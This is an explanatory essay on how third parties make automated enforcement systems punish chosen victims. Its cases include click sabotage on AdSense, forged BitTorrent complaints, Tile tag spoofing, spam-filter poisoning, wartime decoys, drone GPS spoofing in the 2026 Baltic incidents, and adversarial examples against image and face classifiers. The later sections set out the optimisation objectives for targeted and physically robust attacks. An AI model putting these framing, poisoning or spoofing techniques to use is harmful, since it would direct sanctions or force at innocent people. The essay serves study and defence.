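# How third parties turn automated enforcement on others by planting its triggers

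## What does it mean to steer an enforcement system?

An enforcement system is an automated system that imposes a sanction or uses force when it detects certain features. Such systems close accounts, block network traffic, freeze payments, report people to the authorities and guide weapons. The features that set one off are its triggers, and the party that runs it is its operator. Steering an enforcement system means deliberately making it act against a target chosen by someone other than its operator. The person who steers it is the attacker, and the party it acts against is the victim. The attacker need not break into anything. It is often enough to know roughly what triggers the system and to make those triggers appear where the system will link them to the victim.

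An early and simple case comes from online advertising. Google's AdSense programme pays website owners when visitors click on the ads it places on their sites. Some owners clicked on their own ads to raise their income, so Google built software to detect and expel them. In 2009 the security technologist Bruce Schneier described, in *Why Framing Your Enemies Is Now Virtually Child's Play*, how people then built bots to click on the ads on competitors' sites, hoping that Google would expel the competitors. (Schneier calls the site owners "advertisers", but Google calls them "publishers" and the advertisers are the companies that pay for the clicks.) Because such a bot is meant to be detected, it works best with the crude, repetitive clicking that a real fraudster would avoid.

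### From features to a sanction

Most enforcement systems share a skeleton. The system observes some features, x. It attributes x to a party i. It computes a score f(x), and it applies a threshold t:

sanction i if f(x) ≥ t

For AdSense, x includes the time of each click, duplicate clicks and other click patterns, as Google (2011) explained to site owners. Party i is the account that hosts the ad, and the sanction is closing that account. The score may be a simple count or the output of a neural network. People may also be involved in the process. Google said that a member of its traffic team examined the affected account after the software raised an alarm.

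The formula leaves out what the operator cares about. Google wants to stop people from collecting money for clicks that reflect no interest in the ad, but its software detects only clicks. This allows two kinds of error. The feature x can look like a violation when none has occurred, or the violation can be real but committed by somebody other than i. The competitors' bots caused the second kind. Their clicks were worthless to the advertiser, but the site's owner was wrongly held responsible for them.

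Google has partly closed that gap through its rules. In *What is sabotage and how to prevent it*, Google acknowledges that a third party may generate invalid activity without the publisher's knowledge, but still holds the publisher responsible for the validity of the clicks. Its rules on closed accounts allow it to disable an account over invalid traffic "from any source". There is a decent argument for this strictness, since the publisher earns money from the clicks and an exception for strangers' clicks would let any fraudster escape by blaming a stranger. But the rule also means that an attacker doesn't need to imitate the publisher. The victim then has little evidence to use in an appeal, because under the policy in *Resources for publishers*, Google discloses neither the source nor the timing of invalid clicks. Yet to appeal, the publisher must maintain in good faith that the clicks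 did not result from its own actions or negligence.

Steering an enforcement system against someone produces one kind of false positive, a term that here covers any case in which the system detects a violation that did not occur or blames someone who did not commit it. (*False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives several narrower definitions, such as the classification of harmless activity as malicious.) Operators often quote a system's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, but precision is a poor guide to how easily others can steer the system. Suppose that 99 of every 100 accounts a system closes belong to real fraudsters. That figure describes the cases that happened to arise. An attacker who knows what triggers the one mistaken closure can trigger it on demand, against a person of the attacker's choosing. The 99 correct closures then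 make the victim's appeal harder to win, because they give the operator a good reason to disbelieve it.

### Planting, identity forgery and poisoning

An attacker can exploit each part of the skeleton. Planting adds something to x where the system will attribute it to the victim, such as in an account, a file, a payment history or a physical scene. The click bots did this, as did saboteurs after Google began to lower the search ranking of sites with links from "link farms", which are sites that exist to link to other sites. According to Schneier, the saboteurs built link farms that linked to their competitors. In his plainest example, which involves no computer, a company sold a liquid containing identification codes for owners to paint on their belongings as proof of ownership. Schneier remarked that he would paint it on someone else's belongings and then call the police.

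In identity forgery, the attacker targets attribution by committing the triggering act and making it appear to come from the victim. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (Kumar, Raymaker and Specter, 2025) describes an example. Tile sells small Bluetooth tags for keys and bags. Because stalkers can hide these tags on other people, Tile's app lets anyone scan for unfamiliar tags nearby. An attacker can record the identifiers that an honest owner's tag broadcasts and rebroadcast them somewhere else. A person who scans there will see the honest owner's tag, although it may be miles away, because nothing in the scan proves that a genuine tag sent the signal. The app supplies only the detection half of an enforcement system and punishes nobody itself, but a penalty exists on paper. Owners who want to hide their tags from scans, as a protection against thieves, must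 first verify their identity and accept a $1 million fine if a court convicts them of using Tile to stalk.

In 2008, Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy drew real copyright complaints to machines that had shared nothing, as they reported in *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks*. Firms working for copyright holders monitored BitTorrent, a network in which users exchange pieces of files directly. A coordinating server lists the network addresses taking part in each exchange, and many of the firms treated a listed address as proof of infringement. Some servers accepted any address a participant supplied, so the researchers supplied the addresses of other devices at their university. Formal takedown notices arrived for three printers (nine notices), a desktop computer (five) and a wireless access point (four).

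Those 18 notices were among 281 that the experiment drew. The rest named the researchers' own measuring machines, which had asked for lists of participants but had not uploaded or downloaded any files. The yield was low because only about 5% of the file exchanges ran through servers that accepted a false address. The researchers found no sign of a check that would have caught a false address.

Poisoning changes f rather than the victim's behaviour or identity. The attacker corrupts the training data or the rules so that the victim's ordinary features become triggers. Spam filters are the familiar example, because they learn from mail that someone has labelled as spam. If an attacker sends junk full of the words that a certain legitimate sender uses, the filter may come to associate those words with junk. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues,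 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make one such filter useless. That attack sabotages the operator and has no particular victim. The paper's "focused" attacks come closer to steering, because they stopped a victim from receiving specific emails and so, in effect, made the filter block a correspondent of the attacker's choice.

### Neighbouring cases

Evasion has the opposite aim from steering. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a filter wants to keep the message's score low, while an attacker who steers wants to raise somebody else's score. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, call the first kind of attack false-negative, or evasion, and the second false-positive. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the same US standards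 agency, use "evasion" more broadly, for any altered input that changes a deployed model's prediction in either direction to suit the attacker. Here "evasion" means only false-negative attacks.

Someone steers an enforcement system when they use a decoy or false signal to direct its force at a party they picked. A decoy that only absorbs force doesn't steer the system. For example, an inflatable tank in an empty field that draws a missile wastes an enemy weapon but hurts nobody.

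In a hijacking, the attacker takes over the system's controls, for example by breaking into a moderator's account to ban a rival or seizing a drone's command link to fly it. A steered system still runs as its operator set it up and on its operator's authority, so its logs may look normal. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar distinction in machine learning between an attacker who controls the data a model reads and one who controls the model or its source code.

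Two other terms describe techniques that can serve any of these aims. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output, often with no change that a person would notice. It is a separate question how far such images can make a recognition model report a violation that did not happen. Spoofing is sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. The definitions in NIST's *spoofing* range from faking a sender's address to sending false satellite-navigation signals that shift a device's computed position. A smuggler might use spoofing to hide a ship, or an attacker might use it to send a weapon across a border.

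The hard cases mostly depend on intention, which no system observes. Michelle Jaworski reported for the Daily Dot that Nick Reineke, a YouTube creator, lost AdSense after a fan's clicks on the ads. As in sabotage, a third party produced the trigger and the creator was penalized. But a fan who clicks to help isn't trying to get anyone punished, so this is an accidental false positive, even though the clicks may look the same to Google as sabotage.

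An honest but mistaken report is harder to classify. Someone who reports a neighbour's account because they sincerely believe it belongs to a swindler does deliberately cause the system to act against a particular person. This differs from steering in how the target was chosen. The honest reporter is trying to apply the operator's rule and would withdraw the report on learning that there was no swindle, whereas an attacker, who chose the victim for other reasons, would not. By the same test, a spiteful report of a real violation is not steering either, since the sanction falls where the operator meant it to fall. Someone who reports a rival without caring whether the reports are true is steering the system.

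Piatek and colleagues note that a neighbour could share films over a household's open Wi-Fi, and the household may get the complaint. If the neighbour only wanted free bandwidth or cover, this is evasion that happens to affect a bystander. If the neighbour wanted to get the household into trouble, it is identity forgery. Piatek and colleagues also describe an accidental mix-up, in which a file-sharer leaves a café, the network gives the old IP address to the next customer, and that customer gets the complaint.

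The blamed party can even be a machine. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) describes an attack on the software that a power grid's control centre uses to discard faulty readings. The attacker makes working meters look faulty, so the control centre discards readings it needs. This works the same way as steering, including the blame placed on an innocent party, but the loss falls on the operator. The cases of most concern here are those in which it falls on someone else.

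### The claim that detection invites framing

Schneier concluded from the bots and the link farms that anyone who builds a security system on detection and identification invites attackers to subvert it "so it detects and identifies someone else". He acknowledged that this is sometimes hard, as with leaving another person's fingerprints at a crime scene, but said it is "often very easy" with automated systems, because automation lets the defender check millions of cases cheaply and lets the attacker manufacture triggers just as cheaply. In other words, he expected a high damage ratio, which is the victim's loss divided by what the attacker spent to cause it.

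Designers of other systems have faced the same problem. *FAIR*, a proposal for holding network carriers accountable for the traffic they forward, treats false blame as a general attack on accountability schemes (*FAIR* (2015)). Kumar and colleagues found that Tile is the only large tag network that tries to hold owners accountable for stalking, and also the only one open to framing. Its competitors resist framing because they do not try to prove who owns a stalker's tag.

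The essay gives no figures on how common framing is, and Google disputes that it is common. In 2011 the company described click sabotage as a small fraction of invalid activity. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) published an email in which extortionists demanded $5,000 in bitcoin from a site owner and threatened otherwise to flood the site's ads with bot traffic until Google suspended the account. The owner thought the threat was probably empty, though the account's invalid-traffic figures had risen substantially in the previous month. Google replied that sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that it had safeguards. Google is better placed than anyone to know, but it gave no numbers either, and it can count only the sabotage it recognises. It records the rest as fraud. Complaints from banned publishers are no better a measure, because publishers who committed fraud also have reason to claim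 sabotage.

Google's safeguards include software that looks for signs of sabotage and considers them before enforcement. Schneier had predicted such a step and thought it would solve little. He wrote that if someone builds a system to detect framing, attackers will frame others for framing, and so on. A dishonest publisher could, for instance, click on his own ads in the clumsy style of a saboteur and claim protection, or leave traces that point to a rival as the saboteur. Each new detector also relies on features, so it has the same two gaps.

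The regress assumes that at every level somebody other than the accused can produce the evidence. This is true for clicks, links and broadcast identifiers, but not for an attributable fault, which is a violation whose evidence only the accused could have produced, such as a message signed with a secret key that nobody has stolen. Few of the things that enforcement systems punish leave evidence of that kind, and the drawbacks of requiring it are discussed with the other counter-measures. Schneier's claim is therefore a prediction that could prove right in one domain and wrong in another. His examples of people turning an automated system on someone else all come from commercial websites, where the attacker stood to gain from a competitor's loss.

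## How have decoys and false signals turned weapons on the wrong target?

Armies were imitating the cues that guide bombs decades before click bots existed. Most of their decoys only absorbed attacks, which does not count as steering them. Cases in which someone steered an attack onto other people are rarer and harder to document, because whoever did it seldom admits it and whoever fired may never find out.

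### Fires and beams over Britain

In the autumn of 1940 German aircraft bombed British cities at night, when most crews could not see their targets. A specialist unit with better radio equipment flew ahead and dropped incendiaries, and the crews behind it aimed at the fires, so the trigger was a large fire in roughly the right place. After the raid on Coventry on 14 November, an Air Ministry department under Colonel John Turner began building imitation fires in open country a few miles outside the cities. They were officially called "Special Fire", which was shortened to SF and later became "Starfish".

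Men in a nearby bunker lit baskets of creosote-soaked wood, and released oil and then water onto hot metal to imitate the sudden flares of a burning building. They waited until the first incendiaries had fallen on the city, then lit the decoy while firemen put out the real fires. Timing mattered most, because if they lit the decoy late, the bomber crews that followed would already have found the city.

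Britain eventually built more than 200 of these sites, whose history Colin Dobinson tells in *Fields of Deception* (2000). In one of the best-known successes, in April 1941, decoy fires on Hayling Island drew a large part of a raid meant for Portsmouth, but the bombs killed gunners at an anti-aircraft battery on the island. A commonly repeated estimate is that a little under 1,000 tons of bombs fell on Starfish sites in total. The estimate is based on craters, so it may include bombs from crews that were lost rather than deceived.

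The Germans also navigated by radio. In their simplest system, Knickebein, a ground station sent two overlapping beams, one of dots and one of dashes. A pilot flying down the middle heard a steady tone, and another beam crossed these near the target to mark the point of release. R. V. Jones, the physicist who worked this out for British air intelligence in June 1940, described the response in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). The Royal Air Force transmitted its own dashes on the same frequency, so a pilot in the middle no longer heard a steady tone.

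The British dashes mostly confused pilots, though they gave rise to the popular story that Britain "bent" the beams and led the bombers wherever it liked. Bending a beam would have required the dashes to keep exact time with the German ones, and they didn't. Even confusing pilots required a signal close to the one the German receivers were designed to pick up. On the night of the Coventry raid, the British tried to jam a more accurate system, X-Gerät, with a tone of 1,500 hertz where the Germans used 2,000, and according to Jones a filter in the German receivers removed it.

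Another British device came closer to real misdirection. It picked up a German radio beacon's signal and rebroadcast it from elsewhere, so that a crew taking a bearing on the beacon got the wrong direction. In November 1941 the crew of a Junkers 88 landed at an airfield in Devon, apparently believing they had reached France.

The British could divert German bombers from their targets, but they did not control where the bombs landed. On the night of 8 May 1941, the Luftwaffe sent one force against the Rolls-Royce works at Derby and another against Nottingham, about 15 miles to the east. In Winston Churchill's history of the war, interference with the beams led the first force to bomb Nottingham, while the second, displaced by about the same distance, bombed farmland and killed "two chickens". Local accounts credit a Starfish decoy site in the same farmland. Both may have helped, but they cannot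 each have been fully responsible for diverting the same bombs. Churchill's joke also leaves out the deaths in Nottingham itself, where the raid killed well over a hundred people. If his account is right, protecting Derby led to deaths in Nottingham, although nobody had chosen Nottingham to be bombed in Derby's place.

Churchill thought interference might also explain the German bombs that killed 28 people in neutral Dublin on 31 May 1941. If so, this would be the clearest wartime case of a false signal turning a weapon on a bystander, but the cause is still disputed, and ordinary navigational error would also explain the bombing. Historians are more dismissive of the stage magician Jasper Maskelyne's claim that he "moved" the harbour of Alexandria by building a lit replica along the coast for German bombers to attack. The story rests largely on his own ghostwritten memoir.

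In 1944 Britain did consider choosing who would be hit. Germany was firing V-1 flying bombs at central London but could not see where they landed, so it relied partly on reports from its agents in Britain, all of whom the British security service controlled. The bombs tended to fall short, in the south-eastern suburbs. Jones proposed that the agents report the places where bombs had overshot together with the times at which others had fallen short. The Germans would conclude that they were aiming too far and reduce the range, which would spare the crowded centre but put more bombs on the suburbs, where Jones knew his parents lived. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide that one group of citizens should die in place of another. The agents did send misleading reports, and historians disagree about how far the bombs moved. The plan fits the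 pattern of steering, with Germany as the operator, Britain as the attacker and the suburbs as the victim, although its purpose was to reduce the total number of deaths.

### Informants in Afghanistan

The V-1 reports deceived German officers, who then adjusted the range, and no machine was fooled. After 2001, American forces in Afghanistan were also vulnerable to false reports, but their informants acted in their own interests.

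The journalist Anand Gopal, in *No Good Men Among the Living* (2014), describes how false intelligence led American troops in Afghanistan to raid the wrong people. By early 2002 many Taliban had gone home and most of al-Qaeda had left the country, but American special forces still had orders to find terrorists. Few of them spoke the language or knew the local feuds, so they depended on Afghan strongmen, who received money, contracts and protection in return for help. Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, supplied the Americans with land, labour, guards and intelligence. In Gopal's account, Sherzai's network named tribal and commercial rivals as Taliban, and American troops raided them.

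On 20 December 2001, American aircraft attacked a convoy in eastern Afghanistan and killed dozens of people. Survivors said the convoy was taking tribal elders to the inauguration of Hamid Karzai, the new leader backed by Washington, and that a local warlord, Pacha Khan Zadran, had reported them as al-Qaeda to remove his opponents. The Pentagon maintained that the convoy was a legitimate target and had fired first. A month later, American soldiers raided two compounds in Khas Uruzgan district, killing at least 16 people and capturing 27. The Pentagon later conceded that none of them belonged to the Taliban or al-Qaeda. They supported the new government, and Afghans in the district blamed the raid on false information from political rivals.

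There is little proof of intent in most of these cases. Gopal relied heavily on interviews with survivors and local leaders, who had their own feuds, and an informant may sincerely have believed that a rival was an enemy fighter. But an informant who named a rival lost nothing if the name was wrong, and might gain the rival's land or office, or a reward. The troops often found what they had been told to expect, because compounds full of armed men were common in rural Afghanistan.

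Some of the accused went to Guantánamo Bay. In 2006, Mark and Joshua Denbeaux, lawyers for two of the detainees, calculated from the government's own summaries that Pakistan or the Afghan Northern Alliance had captured 86% of the prisoners whose captors were identified. The United States was offering large rewards for suspects when these captures took place. The figure shows that Americans had rarely seen for themselves what a prisoner was doing when he was captured, though it doesn't measure how many captors lied.

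### Catalytic war

States could be drawn into war by the same manoeuvre. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war", in which a third party deliberately sets two great powers fighting. The usual example was a single missile from an unidentified submarine. If it destroyed an American city during a crisis, Washington might blame Moscow and retaliate before anyone established who had fired. The third party could cause enormous damage with only one weapon.

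At least three things have to go wrong for this to work. The fake attack has to look real, the victim has to blame the wrong state, and it has to retaliate before better evidence arrives. If p₁ is the chance of the first, p₂ the chance of the second given the first, and p₃ the chance of the third given both, then the chance of war is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Cold War strategists mostly thought it unlikely that a third state would use false signals to trick the superpowers into attacking each other. Few states had the means, and any state caught trying would face two furious superpowers.

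James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that new technology raises the danger. Instead of firing a missile, a third party could forge a video of a leader giving orders, feed false data to a warning system, or break into a network while posing as another state. A small state or a terrorist group could afford some of these methods. Johnson also worries that AI-supported warning systems will give leaders less time to decide, and that officers will trust the machine's assessment too readily. In the formula above, cheap forgery raises p₁ and p₂, and haste raises p₃.

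Johnson's argument rests on scenarios, and there is no known case of a third party starting a nuclear or conventional war by deceiving an AI warning system. More sensors could also make forgery harder, because a false missile would have to appear on all of them at once. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because ground radar did not confirm them. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and no third party was involved. Having a person make the decision doesn't by itself explain the good outcome, since people also approved the raid on Khas Uruzgan, but Petrov could check the satellite report against radar that did not depend on it.

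### The Baltic incidents of 2026

Ukraine has attacked Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland with long-range drones throughout 2026. The ports are close to NATO territory, and Ust-Luga, a frequent target, is about 30 kilometres from Estonia. Some of the drones have ended up in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Finland, and the governments involved disagree about whether anyone sent them there.

Most such drones navigate at least partly by satellite. A receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from four or more satellites. Those signals are very faint by the time they arrive, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, distinguishes jamming, which overwhelms the receiver with noise so that it can't compute a position, from spoofing, which sends it a stronger, counterfeit signal so that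 it computes the wrong position.

A little algebra shows what a wrong position does. Suppose that a drone is at x, its target is at w, and the counterfeit signals shift its computed position by e. The autopilot works with x + e. It flies on until x + e equals w, which happens when the drone is really at

x = w − e

If spoofing shifts a drone's computed position 100 kilometres east, the drone comes down 100 kilometres west of its target. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), relaying interviews in the Telegraph, describes the same effect, in which a drone whose computer places it too deep inside Russia corrects its course west, towards NATO. The trigger is a match between the computed position and the stored target, and spoofing makes that match occur over another country's territory.

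Jamming can also send a drone across a border, though less predictably. Without a satellite position, a drone has to estimate its movement from its own instruments, as the legal journal Just Security notes in discussing the incidents. Errors in that estimate accumulate. If the instruments don't detect a crosswind of 10 metres per second, the drone drifts 36 kilometres sideways in an hour, which is more than the distance from Ust-Luga to Estonia.

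The first cluster of crashes came in March. A drone crashed in Lithuania on 23 March, and two days later one came down in the Krāslava area of Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. OSW, a Polish state research centre, judged that Russian electronic warfare had probably thrown all three off course during attacks on Primorsk and Ust-Luga. On 29 March, two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland. The authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised.

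The strike with the largest consequences came on 7 May, when two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot at Rezekne, 40 kilometres from the border. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports damage to four empty tanks and a smouldering patch of about 30 square metres. Nobody was hurt. Latvian officials first said they had held fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people on the ground. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said instead that drones must be shot down. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said he had lost her trust, and he resigned on 10 May. Siliņa later resigned too, and a new government took office on 28 May, according to DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026).

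The fall of the government seems far out of proportion to the physical damage. But DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, also describes domestic grievances that were escalating at the time, and Latvians were as angry about their own air defences as about the drones. Whoever diverted the drones could hardly have counted on the government falling.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia after the pilot confirmed the target by eye. Livingstone calls it the first time an allied jet downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day an alert over another drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters and closed the city's airport. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June.

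The incursions continued into the autumn. On 1 September Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. One flew towards the city of Narva but turned back before reaching it, and another crossed into the south-east of the country about half an hour later (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Overnight into 11 November, at least four drones entered the Baltic states, again during a Ukrainian strike on Russia's north-west (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*).

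### Did Russia choose where the drones went?

Ukraine has made two separate claims. On 31 March the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine had intelligence indicating that Russia deliberately redirected drones towards the Baltic countries and Finland to stir up tension, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). In May, after Rezekne, he blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". The second claim is easy to believe, because any country under attack would try to turn drones away from its ports. Only the first claim, that Russia meant the drones to go to NATO countries, describes steering.

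Höller treats Sybiha's statement after Rezekne as the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses this tactic. Sybiha is a senior official whose government knows where it sent its drones, but that government had just hit an ally's fuel depot and had strong reason to blame Moscow. It also can't infer much about what Russian operators intended from knowing its own targets.

Moscow's replies are no more helpful. Vladimir Putin's government denies electronic interference in general and calls such accusations a Western smear, as Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes. On the drones, Russian officials have accused the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. DFRLab traces this claim to a map that Mash, a Kremlin-linked Telegram channel, published on 26 March. State television and senior officials then repeated the claim.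 Asked in July for evidence, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that the military could see what flew from where and that Russia was not going to prove anything to anyone, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Кремль* (2026). The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the Rezekne flights, which entered Latvia from the Russian side.

Lithuania has offered the most specific technical evidence. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of its communications regulator, told Reuters in May that Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said they could reach 450 kilometres but did not explain how this was measured. The interference spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks. Online bus timetables in the port of Klaipėda then stop working because they rely on GPS to track the buses.

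Those transmitters are real evidence of capacity, but they may have little to do with Rezekne or Auvere. Signals at GPS frequencies travel more or less in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from a low aircraft. A standard approximation for the range in kilometres, with both heights in metres, is

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna 30 metres above the ground can reach an aircraft 450 kilometres away only if the aircraft is at nearly 11,000 metres, the cruising height of an airliner. The same antenna can reach a drone at 500 metres only within about 115 kilometres. Rezekne is about 350 kilometres from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, and Auvere is close to 600. For a drone flying low towards Ust-Luga, a transmitter on the Russian mainland near the port therefore fits much better than one in Kaliningrad, and it would be the natural choice if the aim were to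 protect the port. However, the experts whom BB.LV cites give a powerful Kaliningrad transmitter the key role, and Livingstone also places the source there.

Estonia's military intelligence leaned towards that reading when the first such drone crashed there in August 2025. Colonel Ants Kiviselg said the jamming served to shield Russian strategic sites and was not directed at Estonia or NATO (TVP World, 2025). An analysis from the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reaches a similar conclusion about the 2026 incidents. According to the analysis, Ukraine had launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia. Relatively few had strayed over a border, and those had done so mainly because Russia relied on electronic warfare to make up for its limited air defences.

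That low proportion is evidence against a large and effective campaign to push drones into NATO countries, but it doesn't exclude an occasional attempt. The number of strays is also uncertain. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers the start of 2025 to May 2026, mixes Russian and Ukrainian drones with others that came from Belarus, and is probably an undercount. The Narva drone of 1 September turned away from Estonia at the last moment, which fits poorly with the theory of deliberate redirection, though a single flight proves little.

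To aim a drone at the Rezekne depot, Russia would have had to create a false shift of exactly w − p under the equation above, where p is the depot's position. It would have had to know or guess the drone's programmed target and keep the false position consistent as the drone moved. A drone with other sensors may reject the false signal or finish its attack by camera. *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States*, by Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian ambassador, says that pushing a drone over a border is technically easier than guiding it to a particular installation, but gives no measurements. Just Security, which leaves open whether the diversions were deliberate, says that spoofing can in some cases redirect a drone to specific coordinates.

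A drone that hits something as recognisable as a fuel depot or a chimney may not have been aimed at it. Martin Herem, a former commander of the Estonian armed forces, told ERR News that the Auvere drone might have been meant for a chimney somewhere in Russia and strayed from its coordinates. If it had image recognition, it could have picked out a similar chimney in the wrong country by itself. Herem also did not rule out a cunning Russian provocation.

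On the public evidence, Russian interference probably caused most of the Ukrainian strays, and the claim that Russia selected Rezekne or Auvere remains unproven. Something in between is also possible. Russian operators may have noticed that their defences sent some drones into NATO countries and seen no reason to stop. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House says that the operations cost Moscow nothing and have had no consequences for it. If the operators merely accept the strays, they are defending a port at the expense of bystanders, much as the neighbour who borrows a household's Wi-Fi leaves it with the complaint. If they choose a false position because it leads to Latvia, they are steering. Recovered flight logs, together with recordings of the counterfeit signals, could help to distinguish the two, but no government has published a set that does so. (Who would be legally responsible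 in either case is a separate matter, taken up below with the law on deceiving weapons.)

Russia has used the incidents, whatever caused them. Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) describes an effort to pressure the Baltic states and shift the political consequences of Ukraine's campaign. After the Rezekne strike, which involved drones from that campaign, pro-Kremlin channels spread false reports that a drone had hit a passenger train and that five people had died. On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service warned Latvia that NATO membership would not protect it from retaliation for supposedly hosting Ukrainian drone crews, and a day later Peskov said that the military was preparing a response, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Preparing ‘Appropriate’ Response After Latvia Accused of Hosting Ukrainian Drones* (2026) reported.

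Baltic officials fear that attackers could next forge a drone's identity. Bajarūnas describes a warning from Lithuanian intelligence that Russia was considering attacks on Baltic infrastructure with captured, repaired or copied Ukrainian drones. An attacker who programs the drone himself doesn't need to spoof it and can aim it as precisely as its navigation allows. The Ukrainian parts in the wreckage would implicate Kyiv. The goal would be to start a quarrel between Ukraine and its allies, which resembles catalytic war on a small scale. Lithuania's defence minister said there was no evidence of a final decision, a date or a target, and Bajarūnas calls the operation plausible but not imminent.

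It cannot explain Rezekne, because Sybiha confirmed that Ukraine had launched those drones. Later cases are less certain. When a drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November, the Latvian military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without establishing where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Even the source of radio interference can be hard to find. After two large waves of GPS jamming in northern Europe that month, a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the disruption over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

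## How can a recognition model be made to see a violation that is not there?

The Auvere drone may have mistaken an Estonian chimney for a Russian one without anyone causing the error. People can also cause such errors deliberately with adversarial examples, which researchers first reported in 2013. Most research on them has dealt with evasion, such as malware that a scanner classifies as clean. Steering instead requires an innocent input that the model classifies as a violation.

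### Choosing the mistake

An image classifier takes an image x and gives each class y that it knows a probability, P(y | x). To evade it, an attacker searches for a small change d that makes the correct class unlikely:

minimise P(correct class | x + d), changing no pixel by more than ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong answer. If that answer is y*, the search becomes

maximise log P(y* | x + d), changing no pixel by more than ε

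Taking the logarithm makes the search easier without changing which d is best. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability. The attacker then nudges every pixel in the direction that helps and repeats the process, often a few hundred times.

Small changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a model that simply multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts all n values by ε, each in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

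ε × n × m

where m is the average size of the weights. Even a small colour image, 224 pixels square, has 150,528 values, so the total can be large when ε is too small to see. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but over short distances they often behave in much the same way.

Targeted attacks are usually harder than evasion, because an evader facing a classifier with 1,000 classes can accept any of 999 wrong answers, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. This difference disappears in the many enforcement systems that have just two answers, "allowed" and "violation". In one respect evasion is harder, because a virus still has to work after its author has disguised it, whereas someone framing another person can start from any harmless file.

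### Objects and faces

Early adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, and this suggested that real systems might be safe. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round the problem by searching for a pattern that works on average over many views:

maximise the average over g of log P(y* | g(x + d))

Each g is one way the object might appear to the classifier, with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. The variations also included the colour errors of the researchers' 3D printer. A penalty for visible change kept the pattern close to the original.

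Researchers printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. A baseball patterned to look like an espresso to the classifier was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The wider the range of views a pattern has to work from, the more the object's surface has to change.

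The turtle fooled a classifier that must attach one of its labels to every picture, although it is often cited as though it had fooled a gun detector. A gun detector first has to find an object and can report that there is none. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the model and picked the class "rifle" at random. Their experiment showed that changing viewpoints are not a defence in themselves, but it falls far short of showing that a weapon could be made to fire at the wrong person, a scenario discussed in the next section.

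In face recognition, the class an attacker chooses is a person. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for somebody else. In one test, a male author passed for the actress Milla Jovovich. They mainly studied models whose workings they knew in full. Two years later, in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to design glasses that achieved both effects.

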